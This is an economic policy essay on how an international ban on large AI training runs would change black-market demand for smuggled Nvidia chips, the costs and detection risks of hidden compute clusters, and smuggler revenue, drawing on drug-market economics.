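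The rule restricts how people use chips, but its penalties fall on chip suppliers and data center owners. A Chinese company that rents too many chips in Malaysia breaks no Chinese law, and the data center's owner has far more to lose. The rule is therefore a better test of how commercial data centers respond to a ban on one kind of use than of how users would.

### Where the chips went

The data centers responded within days. By November 25, sellers were offering unusually large numbers of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s, according to three people whom CNBC interviewed and Stan cites. One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule and said one seller had given it as the reason for selling. The other two said the chips had been on their way to data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis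 counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

It is unknown how many of these chips will end up in China. Selling them there would require a license or smuggling, and the owners had other lawful options. Stan reports that data centers in Asia were already offering spare capacity to American customers and that rental prices had dipped. Nvidia had also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would leave smugglers with fewer to divert.

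The dip in rents is better evidence about demand than anything in the Chinese price data. The number of chips running in Asian data centers can't change much in a week, and switching some off or selling them would have pushed rents up. Rents fell anyway, so demand for chips in those data centers must have fallen. The size of the drop is uncertain, and it may not last, since it appears in only a few days of prices. But it shows that a restriction on use can reduce demand quickly when it applies to established businesses that own large buildings at known addresses and depend on Nvidia for their next shipment.

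The Chinese companies that lost their rented chips still wanted computing power. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now do more of their training at home and run more inference overseas. If so, the rule will increase demand for smuggled chips inside China even as it reduces demand in Malaysia. A week before the rule came out, server prices had already reached $2.8 million, so the $3.4 million price is not clear evidence of this shift. However, buyers may have expected the rule, since Nvidia's quota was already making it harder to rent abroad.

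A training ban covering both China and the United States would leave the owners of displaced chips worse off. The sellers of November 2026 could look for American customers, who were free to train models of any size. Under a joint ban, those customers would face the same limits, and the chips would be worth only what people would pay for inference, small training runs and other permitted work. A Chinese developer could no longer move a large training run home, because it would be illegal there too.

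## Who would still want smuggled chips if large training were illegal?

Most known buyers of smuggled chips seem to be commercial buyers, who want to make money from them. Others are strategic buyers, usually states, who want chips for power or security. Epoch AI's estimate does not divide the chips by purpose, so nobody can say what share of today's demand would survive a training ban. But we can consider whether buyers with each motive would still turn to smugglers.

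Suppose the United States and China have both joined a treaty like the MIRI draft, under which inference stays lawful in registered facilities and members can sell each other chips.

### Running existing models and renting out chips

A Chinese company that runs chatbots on smuggled servers buys from smugglers because US law prevents it from buying from Nvidia. Under the treaty, it could order the servers legally if it put them in a registered facility. At November 2026 black-market prices, this could save it more than $2 million per server. Inspectors would monitor the chips, but a company that only runs chatbots would have little to hide.

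Lawful chips would probably also be easier to get. Developers would have to find other uses for the clusters they now use for large training runs, and they could switch many of them to inference.

Some evidence suggests that buyers lose interest in smuggled chips when they can get lawful ones. Black-market demand appeared to fall after the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether the buyers returned to the black market. The H20 is much slower than an H100 at training but fairly good at inference, so the buyers who lost interest were probably not planning large training runs. The reverse happened in November 2026, when both of China's lawful routes to Nvidia computing (renting abroad and buying cards weak enough to comply with US rules) were running short, according to Downing, and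 smuggled servers were selling for several times their US price.

Old chips also became more expensive. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were repurposing gaming cards. An A100 server usually has eight chips, which together have about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, one server would take about 13 years to reach the main training limit of 10^24 FLOP. A buyer could link many servers together, but it seems more likely that most wanted them for inference or small experiments.

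Companies that rent out smuggled chips want them only as long as customers will rent them. Most of those customers could move to registered facilities. The rest would be doing work that inspectors would not allow, and a company that knowingly rented to them would risk its whole business for a few clients.

This part of the market could survive under a different ban. If governments prohibited large training but the United States kept its export controls, a Chinese inference company would need a smuggler as much as it does now. It would also need one if governments restricted inference too.

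### Training models for sale

A company that trains models for sale would lose its business under the ban. It could not advertise an illegal model, sign contracts with large customers or raise money from investors whose lawyers ask where the model was trained. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause on the largest general AI models, argues in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that losing this business incentive would "help to reduce the amount of underground AI development".

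A stronger claim, plausible for China, is that most black-market demand would disappear along with the business motive. The appliance company's order of 2,400 chips was more than forty times as large as all the university purchases that C4ADS found in government records combined. State buyers presumably conceal some of their purchases, but they would account for most of the demand only if they had taken more than 330,000 H100-equivalents, half of Epoch AI's middle estimate of the total.

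An illegal model would also have to compete with existing models, which would stay legally available. The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the draft's main limit. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a run of that size would need 16,000 H100s running for a year. At the $50,000 per chip that smugglers charged in 2025, the chips alone would cost $800 million. Someone with only 390 H100s could exceed the limit in a month, but would probably end up with a worse model than customers could already rent.

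Further training a powerful model that is free to download would be cheaper. A thousand H100s could add 10^25 FLOP of training in about four months, a hundred times the draft's limit for such models. The chips would cost about $50 million at the same price. It is uncertain whether the result would be better than the best lawful models, but a private buyer could afford to try.

Secret training would also take less computation if algorithms kept improving. After five more years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, matching a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^24, which 390 H100s could do in two months. After ten years it would take less than 10^22, and anyone could do it lawfully on sixteen H100s in about a week. Unless the ban also slows research, this seems to cast doubt on PauseAI's expectation that private groups could not secretly gather enough resources to train human-level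 AI until at least a decade after the big technology companies could.

The MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms, partly because progress can come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2.

### Ways to profit from an illegal model

The safest way to profit from an illegal model is to use it privately. A trading firm could use one to predict prices, or a drug company could use one to choose molecules, and customers would see only the trades or the drugs. The firm would not need advertisements or outside investors, although its engineers, and perhaps its accountants, would know about the model. This is a gap in the argument that a ban removes the business motive. But the firm would need a model clearly better than the lawful ones, in a field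 where that advantage was worth tens of millions of dollars.

Other companies might sell an illegal model and lie about its origin. Under a simple ban on large training, a developer could say that a run of 10^25 FLOP had taken only 9 × 10^23, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise. This would be harder under the MIRI draft, because inspectors also check that the smaller runs they approve use only permitted methods. A developer with a surprisingly good model would have to match it to a run that the inspectors had seen. The developer could also claim to have finished training before the ban. That might work in the first year, when companies would still have unreleased models, but it would become less plausible over time.

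The effect of a ban is harder to predict because anyone with access to a trained model can copy its parameters (weights). A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter, so it would fit in the memory of sixteen H100s. The draft lets people keep that many without registration. One illegal training run could therefore supply thousands of users, each running the model on a small, lawful set of chips.

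Because a trained model can be copied, a single illegal run would be much more dangerous, but demand for smuggled chips would probably be lower. Ten groups that all wanted the same illegal model would need only one large cluster between them. The developer would also have trouble charging all ten, because the first customer could pass the weights on to the others. A government that wanted the model might find it cheaper to steal the weights than to buy chips.

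### States

State buyers might still want smuggled chips because they do not need customers. *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US export blacklist and has deep ties to the Chinese military, bought two Nvidia H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes another blacklisted institution that keeps obtaining Nvidia technology. US lawmakers worry that such chips will help China design weapons and analyze intelligence.

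A training ban would hardly affect a purchase as small as the university's. Two H200s calculate about as fast as two H100s, so they would need around 16 years to reach the main training limit. They are also far below the draft's limit on unregistered chips. But the university would still need a seller, and the United States might keep refusing to supply China's military even if it allowed other sales.

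Militaries would have a new reason to hide their larger projects. Today, an army that analyzes intelligence with thousands of chips can keep foreigners out of its data center. If large training were illegal, it would have to do this work in a registered facility, where foreign inspectors could monitor it. It might then prefer a hidden cluster, even if it didn't intend to train a forbidden model.

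A state might also want to build superintelligence before anyone else. Scher and colleagues say the two main threats to their agreement are countries that never join and covert state projects inside member countries. They think large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may start building them as they realize how much is at stake.

States that want hidden chips don't always need smugglers. China could take chips from its own factories or leave some out of its declaration to inspectors, and the United States could do the same with Nvidia's chips. A government without a chip industry has fewer ways to get them. The Shenzhen dealer whom Stan describes as selling to Russians and Iranians might keep those customers, especially if their countries stayed outside the treaty. Part of the remaining demand could then move from Chinese companies to foreign governments.

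### Criminals and committed researchers

Criminals could use AI chips for fraud or hacking, but they can already download capable models for free, and a few chips are enough to run one. There is little sign that criminal groups buy AI chips for their own use today, and a limit on large training runs would not give them much reason to start. (Smuggling chips for other people is a different business, and it could become more attractive.)

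Some researchers would want to continue even without a financial motive, perhaps because they believed that more advanced AI would cure diseases or that the ban was a terrible mistake. According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them and encourage their colleagues to report violations.

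Most of these researchers could not afford $50 million of smuggled chips. They could do illegal work on algorithms with far fewer chips, because researchers often test a new training method on a small model first. So they might do a lot to undermine the ban without adding much to demand for chips.

### The argument that a ban drives AI work underground

Critics of a pause think that careful developers would obey the law, while less careful ones would work in secret or move to countries without a ban. Illegal labs could also stay in member countries and rent chips abroad. If governments made an exception for national security, development would move from companies to militaries, where outsiders would be even less able to check whether it was safe. *We're Not Ready* similarly warns that if regulation has too many loopholes, people who are concerned about the risks might leave AI development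 altogether, while those who are less concerned "race ahead".

This could all be true even if demand for smuggled chips fell sharply. Suppose 100 organizations buy smuggled chips before a ban, and five of them would ignore any law. After the ban, the other 95 stop buying, and three organizations that used to train openly start. The share of buyers who ignore the law rises from 5 percent to 100 percent, while the number of buyers falls from 100 to eight. Someone worried about superintelligence would still want to know what those eight were doing.

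Supporters of a pause reply that these scenarios describe a badly enforced ban. They are partly right, since an illegal lab can rent chips abroad only if some country lets it. But a ban gives the remaining buyers a reason to pay much more for chips than before, and enforcement would be harder if they were willing to.

A ban on large training could make an illegal lead in AI last for years, because lawful rivals who would otherwise catch up would have to stop. Suppose a better model would earn a trading firm an extra $50 million a year. If rivals catch up in six months, the firm gains $25 million. If they can't catch up, and the firm has a 30 percent chance of being caught each year, it can expect to gain about $97 million over five years, before subtracting the cost of the chips, the cost of hiding them and the possible penalties. For a state, the gain could be a lasting military advantage,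 which is hard to express in dollars.

This scarcity effect would be weaker if several groups cheated, because they would compete with each other. Theft would also weaken it. The effect would be strongest for the first successful cheater, whom it is most important for the ban to stop.

Much of today's demand is defensive. A Chinese AI company buys smuggled chips partly because its competitors will train a better model next year, and it will lose customers if it doesn't match them. Under a ban, those competitors would have to stop too. The draft's restrictions on research are also meant to stop lawful models from improving through better algorithms, so nobody would need more chips to keep up. A ban would therefore remove a motive that probably affects far more buyers than the hope of a secret lead.

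A ban would ease the pressure to keep up with rivals only if people believed those rivals had stopped. A company could probably rely on competitors being unable to sell a new model openly. A government would have less reason to feel safe, because another state could use such a model without releasing it. If China or the United States suspected the other of running a large training project, the pressure would return and might be stronger than it is today. States' demand for smuggled chips would therefore depend a lot on how much they trusted the inspections.

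### Hoarding chips until the ban ends

Some buyers who expected the ban to end might store chips so that they could start training as soon as it did. Stored chips need no electricity or cooling, so they would be easier to hide than running chips.

Anyone hoarding chips until the ban ends could wait a long time. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after years of successful research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They want governments to be prepared for a halt of decades. The chips could become obsolete in that time. PauseAI points out that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a server that costs $400,000 today would have no more computing power than a $25,000 one bought ten years later. Hoarding would make more sense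 if the ban also stopped the development of better chips, as PauseAI would like. The rise in A100 prices shows that old hardware can gain value when new hardware is hard to get, but the people who bought those servers could use them immediately.

A company that expected the ban to end could also put its chips in a registered facility. The chips would earn money from inference in the meantime and be ready for training when the law changed. A secret hoard would be better only for someone who expected to lose access to registered chips, or who thought another country was about to break the agreement.

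Governments are the most likely to want a secret reserve of chips in case the agreement suddenly collapsed. The draft lets existing chips remain in use, so a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this concern and say that if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The best time to buy a reserve would be before the ban took effect, so black-market demand might rise for a while before it fell.

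The table compares demand for smuggled chips under the MIRI draft with demand in late 2026. It assumes both China and the United States have joined. If they banned only large training and the United States kept its export controls, demand in the first row would be mostly unchanged.

| Motive | Change in demand | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models or renting out chips | Reduced | Most of the work could move to lawful chips in registered facilities |
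| Training models for sale | Removed | Developers could not openly sell, advertise or raise money, and a false origin would be hard to defend |
| Keeping up with commercial rivals | Removed | Lawful rivals would have to stop too |
| Training models for private business use | Reduced | Most firms would not take the risk, though a successful illegal model could be worth more |
| Small state research projects | Unchanged | They need few chips and no customers, and the United States might still refuse to supply them |
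| Large secret state projects | Strengthened | A lead could last longer, and foreign inspectors could monitor registered facilities |
| Crime | Unchanged | Criminals can run free models on a few chips |
| Research out of conviction | Unchanged | The motive would survive, but most researchers could not afford many chips |
| Hoarding | Strengthened | Some states would want a reserve in case the ban ended or collapsed |

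## How much does it cost a buyer to keep a cluster hidden?

Under a ban, anyone who still wanted to train a forbidden model would have to pay for secrecy as well as chips, and would have to account for the risk that the police would find the cluster. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. They weigh the gain against the expected punishment, which is the punishment multiplied by the probability of receiving it. A $20 million fine with a 10 percent chance of conviction therefore counts as a cost of $2 million.

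A prison sentence also has a monetary cost, which Becker calculates by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on freedom. The same sentence therefore costs a well-paid person more. An AI engineer who earns $1 million a year would lose $20 million in pay during the 20-year maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill, before discounting the later years' pay.

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of conviction deters as much as doubling the fine. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, and he infers that the offenders liked taking risks. Those crimes included murder, burglary and car theft, so the studies are poor evidence about companies that buy servers.

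Detection matters more for a hidden training run than for a burglary. In Becker's model of crime, an offender keeps the gain even if convicted, and the punishment is subtracted from it. If police found a cluster halfway through training, they would stop the run, and the owner would lose the chips and the unfinished model as well as being punished.

### What secrecy adds to the bill

Some of the cost of hiding a cluster comes from using the chips less efficiently. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), a MIRI simulation study, finds that spreading a large training run over scattered hardware would roughly triple the hardware cost, but the run would still be affordable.

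Repairs would also be harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a cluster of 390 H100s would have around 68 failures a year. Not every failure destroys a chip, but someone has to deal with each one. The owner would have no warranty or outside repair shop, so he would need his own technician and a stock of spare parts, and he would have to go back to the black market whenever the stock ran out.

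The buyer could not use an ordinary data center either, because the operator would want to know what it was hosting. A commercial operator spreads the cost of generators, cooling and guards across many customers, but the buyer would have to pay for all of this himself, for a single cluster.

Staff would probably cost more than the building. Suppose an engineer would need $2 million to make up for a prison sentence, and there is a 5 percent chance each month that the police find the cluster and arrest everyone. To cover that risk, each engineer would need $100,000 a month on top of normal pay, or $1 million a month for a team of ten. Engineers who believed strongly in the project might accept less. Others might refuse at any price, especially if they could earn a good salary running lawful models in a registered facility.

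Financing is harder to hide than most other parts of a hidden cluster. An ordinary cloud company can insure its servers and borrow against them, but a hidden cluster would need investors willing to put up cash without an enforceable contract. Those investors could hardly sue a partner who kept the chips or disappeared with the money.

### What could expose a cluster

Governments would probably begin looking for hidden clusters by tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips. Officials could start with the makers' sales records and ask each customer where the chips are now. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) expects this first count to find a very large percentage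 of existing chips, which would make it hard to hide any.

Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find this way, because the sales records name a front company and the sellers may show inspectors replicas, as in the Supermicro case. However, many chips in China also have leases, repair bills and loan documents, because their owners had no reason to hide the chips when they bought them. These records would still exist after a ban, and Chinese police could demand to see them. A buyer who wanted chips without such records would have to find them after the ban, when dealers would be more careful about whom they spoke to.

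An employee could also report the cluster. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the risk of leaks and whistleblowing grows with a project's importance and the number of people who know about it. Governments can increase this risk by paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, and the US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. At those rates, if a court fined the owner of a hidden cluster $20 million, a technician who reported it could receive $2 million to $6 million. Few owners could afford to pay every technician that much to stay quiet.

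Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work and note that they have strong precedent. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but much less effective against a state that shelters its own cluster.

Financial investigators might notice the purchase itself. At the 2025 black-market price, 390 H100s would cost about $20 million, and the seller would have to explain the income. Rahman thinks that purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be easy to detect if a private company made them in a market economy. Smaller purchases would presumably be harder to detect, since companies often spend $20 million on equipment.

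Inspections and power records would mostly help confirm a suspicion. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year under their last arms control treaty. Even several hundred inspections a year would cover only a tiny fraction of the buildings that could hold a small cluster, so inspectors would need a tip to know where to go. Once inside, they might find evidence of other sites.

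### Why the risk grows with time

A buyer who can use smuggled chips openly risks losing them mainly in transit. Customs officers might seize the boxes, but once the servers are running in Shenzhen, the American authorities can't take them back. (The smuggler is less safe, because prosecutors can charge him years later using old records.) If the buyer pays $10 million in advance and there is a 5 percent chance that the shipment never arrives, the chips need to be worth about $10.5 million to him for the purchase to break even.

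The longer a hidden cluster operates, the more likely it is to be found. If the chance of detection were 5 percent each month, the cluster would have a 54 percent chance of staying hidden for a year (0.95^12) and a 29 percent chance of staying hidden for two. Rahman expects this to push illegal developers towards shorter training runs, but finishing sooner takes more chips, and so more money, space and people, any of which could expose the cluster.

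The monthly risk would vary over time. It would probably be highest while the owner was buying chips and hiring staff, and it might rise again whenever an employee left on bad terms. Assuming a constant rate is still a reasonable way to see how quickly small risks add up.

### How valuable a hidden run would have to be

Let C be what the hardware for a training run would cost if the owner could use it openly, and u the number of times more that he has to spend on hardware because he is hiding. Secrecy costs a further s each month, the run takes T months, and the chance of detection in any month is h. If the police find the cluster, the owner pays a penalty F. His chance of finishing undetected is

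q = (1 − h)^T

The owner spends uC on hardware and sT on secrecy whether or not he succeeds. With probability q he gets a finished model worth V, and with probability 1 − q he gets nothing and pays F. He breaks even if

qV = uC + sT + (1 − q)F

and dividing both sides by q gives the smallest value that would make the run worth attempting:

V = (uC + sT + (1 − q)F) / q

As an invented example, let C = 10, u = 3, s = 0.2, T = 12 and F = 20, in millions of dollars. The value of u is in line with Rahman's finding, and the others are only meant to be plausible. Ten million dollars would have bought about 200 H100s on the 2025 black market. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, those chips could do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, six times the draft's main training limit.

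| Monthly chance of detection (h) | Chance of finishing (q) | Value needed (V), millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 32 |
| 1% | 89% | 39 |
| 5% | 54% | 77 |
| 10% | 28% | 166 |
| 20% | 7% | 743 |

Even with no risk of detection (top row), a hidden run costs more than three times as much as an open one, almost entirely because of the extra hardware. At a monthly risk of detection of 5 percent, the run has to be worth nearly eight times as much as the same run in the open, and at 10 percent almost seventeen times.

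Doubling the penalty, F, has a much smaller effect than doubling the risk, h. Raising F from 20 to 40 while h stays at 5 percent increases V from 77 to 94, whereas raising h to 10 percent while F stays at 20 increases V to 166. Most of the loss is the hardware and the unfinished model, which the owner forfeits whatever the penalty is. A government that had to choose between longer sentences and better rewards for informants would probably do better with the rewards.

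The result also depends on u and s, which nobody knows well. At a 5 percent risk, V would fall from 77 to 49 if u were 1.5 instead of 3. V would rise from 77 to 99 if the owner had to pay ten engineers an extra $1 million a month for the risk of prison.

The formula also leaves out what the chips are worth after the run, when the owner could keep using them or perhaps sell them. Including this would lower V. But it also omits the chance that the police discover the run after it ends. A former employee could report it years later, and using the model might attract attention.

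It also assumes that the owner knows h. Suppose he thinks the police are equally likely to have no way of finding him or a 10 percent chance of finding him each month. The average risk in the first month is still 5 percent, but his chance of lasting a year rises from 54 to 64 percent, and V falls to 62. His chance rises because police who can find him will probably do so early, and otherwise he is safe throughout. Governments might therefore deter more people by showing that their methods work than by keeping them secret.

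### Which buyers could justify the cost

Most commercial buyers could not afford to keep a cluster hidden. A company that spends $10 million on chips to rent out expects to earn somewhat more than $10 million from them, not $77 million.

Light enforcement might not deter everyone, though. If the risk of being caught is 1 percent a month, a hidden training run has to be worth about four times what it would cost to do openly. In November 2026, a B300 server cost five or six times the US price on the black market. Anyone who paid that must have expected a gain of a similar size, but unlike the owner of a hidden cluster, they could use the chips openly.

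The decision is closer for the trading firm that could expect about $97 million over five years from a secret model, and a fairly small change in enforcement could settle it. The $97 million figure assumed a 30 percent chance of discovery each year, or roughly 3 percent a month. At that rate the formula gives a V of 56, so the firm might go ahead even after allowing for the penalty if the police caught it later. If the chance of discovery were 5 percent a month, or 46 percent a year, the firm could expect only about $56 million over five years, while V would rise to 77, and it would be better off obeying the law.

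The example favors the firm, because a run that small would probably not produce a better model than those it could lawfully rent. If the firm spent $50 million on chips and gave a free model four months of further training, with a 5 percent risk and the other figures unchanged, the result would have to be worth about $190 million. A year-long run on $800 million of chips, which would match the largest of 2025, would have to produce a result worth about $4.5 billion. The true figure would be higher, because secrecy and penalties at that scale would surely cost more than in the example. Few private groups could raise that much, and those that could would have a lot of lawful business to lose.

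### How small can a cluster be before detection fails?

All these figures depend on h, which nobody has measured. Research on detection suggests that h would vary greatly with cluster size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory examine how well each way of searching for hidden chips would work as facilities got smaller. They conclude that governments could still find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners didn't try to hide them, but that detection gets much harder below that size.

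A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, nothing on the outside is distinctive, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States each use a similar amount of power.

The figure of 10,000 is based on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that size, but the sample included only four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller facilities may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than are publicly known. But they also can't rule out that someone could actively conceal a facility of 10,000 to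 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think this would be difficult at the upper end.

These sizes are far above what the MIRI draft forbids. On its assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach the main training limit in a little over a day. The 390 that could reach it in a month would draw only about half a megawatt, so satellites and power companies would be little help in finding them. Chip records, payments and employees could still expose the owner, so for small clusters h depends mostly on how well those are monitored. MIRI is confident that illegal operations would come to light, which is most convincing for very large ones, because they need so many technicians that somebody is likely to talk. A cluster of 390 chips might need only a handful of people.

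Chip records may not reveal every hidden cluster either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think governments could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic, estimating in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips, enough for more than 700 clusters of 390 chips each. A private buyer could get only a small part of them, since governments or people unwilling to sell would hold many of them.

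Clusters would also become harder to find as training became more efficient. At the recent rate of improvement, a run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years, so C would fall. h would probably fall too, because a smaller cluster needs fewer staff and can be kept in a less conspicuous building. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail, before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of registered ones.

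## Can the black market shrink and still earn more?

Smugglers would probably sell far fewer chips under a training ban because hiding a cluster would be so expensive. But they could still take in more money if prices rose enough. Selling 100 servers at $2 million each brings in $200 million, while selling 400 at $400,000 each brings in $160 million. Economists have studied this problem mostly in the market for illegal drugs, where governments have punished sellers for decades without ending the trade.

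### Why smugglers charge for risk

In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that drug dealers pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. If the police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they want to deliver, and the price has to cover the half kilogram that never arrives. Dealers also want compensation for the risk of prison or violence, just as miners earn more than people who do similar work above ground.

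*How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) breaks down the US retail price of cocaine in 1990. Growing and refining the drug accounted for about 1 percent of the price, compensation for the risk of prison for 24 percent, and compensation for physical danger for 33 percent. Most of the rest covered labor, seizures and smuggling the drug into the country. FedEx would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but a kilogram of cocaine cost about $13,500 more in Miami than at export.

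A street dealer has to earn this compensation from a few grams at a time, while an importer can spread it over many kilograms. Chip smugglers often work in bulk too. Suppose a smuggler wants an extra $1 million to accept the risk of one shipment. That adds $2,500 to the price of each chip in a shipment of 400, but $125,000 per chip if the shipment is a single eight-chip server. If a ban forced smugglers to split up their shipments, and each smaller shipment was still risky, prices could rise a lot even without longer prison sentences.

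The history of cocaine prices doesn't fit the theory well. Caulkins and Reuter think a US cocaine seller in 2005 was probably more than five times as likely to go to prison as one in 1985, yet the price had fallen by three quarters. They still believe that risk raises prices in the long run, but they conclude that modest enforcement produces most of the increase. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, similarly find that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but they find little evidence that a higher risk of arrest or seizure raises them further. They warn that the studies are few and have serious problems.

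Chip smugglers already break US law, so harsher penalties for them might raise prices less than one would expect. But under a training ban, their customers in China would face a serious risk at home for the first time. If introducing enforcement has more effect than increasing it, the ban might change buyers' behavior more than sellers'.

### Pressure on sellers and pressure on buyers

Whether smugglers earn more when prices rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity is below 1, demand is inelastic, and buyers spend more in total because their purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

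Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, build a model around this idea. A drug's full price is what the user pays the dealer plus any cost that the government imposes on the user, such as inconvenience or the risk of punishment. In the simplest version, many sellers compete, and the market price equals the cost of supplying one more unit, including the expected cost of getting caught. If the government puts more pressure on sellers, that cost rises, and for small changes

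change in spending = (1 − e) × change in cost

where both changes are percentages and e is the elasticity. If e is 0.5, a 10 percent increase in sellers' costs makes buyers spend about 5 percent more. If e is 1.5, they spend about 5 percent less.

In this model, higher spending draws more money and labor into smuggling, but it does not make the average smuggler richer, because competition leaves him just enough to cover his costs and risks. Sellers who escape arrest do earn more than before, because the price has risen to cover the losses of those who are caught. Someone who thinks he is unusually good at avoiding the police, or knows which officials to bribe, would therefore have more reason to enter the business after a crackdown.

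Penalties on buyers work differently because the added cost doesn't go to the seller. Suppose 1,000 smuggled servers sell for $400,000 each and e is 0.5. The table compares a crackdown on sellers that doubles the price with a penalty on buyers that raises their cost per server by the same amount.

| | Market price | Buyer's cost of risk | Servers sold | Sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $400,000 | None | 1,000 | $400 million |
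| Crackdown on sellers | $800,000 | None | 707 | $566 million |
| Penalty on buyers | $400,000 | $400,000 | 707 | $283 million |

Sales fall by the same amount in both cases, but smugglers take in twice as much money when the government targets sellers.

There is less evidence on buyers, partly because US drug enforcement concentrates on sellers. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 review of marijuana studies, which found that demand responds to users' legal risk as well as to the price. The size of the response differed between light and heavy users.

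### Comparing a training ban with today's market

A training ban would put pressure on both sides and would also take away many buyers' reason for wanting smuggled chips. A simple formula can combine these effects. It uses four numbers:

- a is surviving demand, the share of today's demand whose motive would remain under the ban.
- m is the new market price as a multiple of today's.
- k is the concealment cost per chip, also as a multiple of today's price.
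- e is the price elasticity of demand.

If a chip costs $50,000 today, *k* = 5 means that the buyer spends or risks another $250,000 to keep it hidden. The factor *k* accounts for buyers who still want to train a forbidden model but find hiding too expensive, while *a* counts only those who lose their motive.

Assume that e is the same at every price. If today's price is 1 and today's buyers have no concealment cost, they buy some quantity D. At a full price of P, they would buy D × P^(−e). Under the ban, only a fraction a of this demand is left, and the full price is m + k, so buyers take aD(m + k)^(−e). Dividing by D gives the new quantity as a share of today's:

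quantity = a(m + k)^(−e)

Sellers receive m for each chip but none of k, so their revenue as a share of today's is

revenue = m × a(m + k)^(−e)

Revenue falls below today's level if this is less than 1, which is the same as

a < (m + k)^e / m

The numbers in the next table are invented. In the first two cases, the price rises fivefold and hiding a chip costs as much as buying it. In the third, the price rises tenfold but buyers don't need to hide their chips, as might happen if governments pursued smugglers and ignored their customers.

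| a | m | k | e | Quantity | Revenue | Revenue falls if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 3% | 16% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 16% | 79% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 25% | 251% | 0.20 |

In the third case, smugglers sell a quarter as many chips as today and earn two and a half times as much. Concealment costs alone can also decide the result. If k were 0 instead of 5 in the second case, quantity would be 22 percent of today's, and revenue would rise to 112 percent.

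If a share a of demand survived and the price rose by a factor of m, revenue would be at most a times m times today's level, even if the remaining buyers did not respond to price at all. If only a tenth of demand survived, the price would have to rise at least tenfold for smugglers to take in as much as they do now. This limit matters because the remaining buyers would probably be less sensitive to price than today's. States might stay in the market while companies left, so price sensitivity, e, could fall along with a.

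Smugglers also have to spend some of their revenue on the goods themselves, which is a trivial sum for cocaine but not for chips. At 2025 prices, someone who bought 1,000 servers for $250,000 each and sold them for $400,000 each would have had $150 million left. If the legal price stayed the same, smugglers would have only about $55 million left in the first case. In the second case, they would sell 158 servers at $2 million each. Their revenue would fall from $400 million to $316 million, but they would have nearly $280 million left, so the trade could become more attractive.

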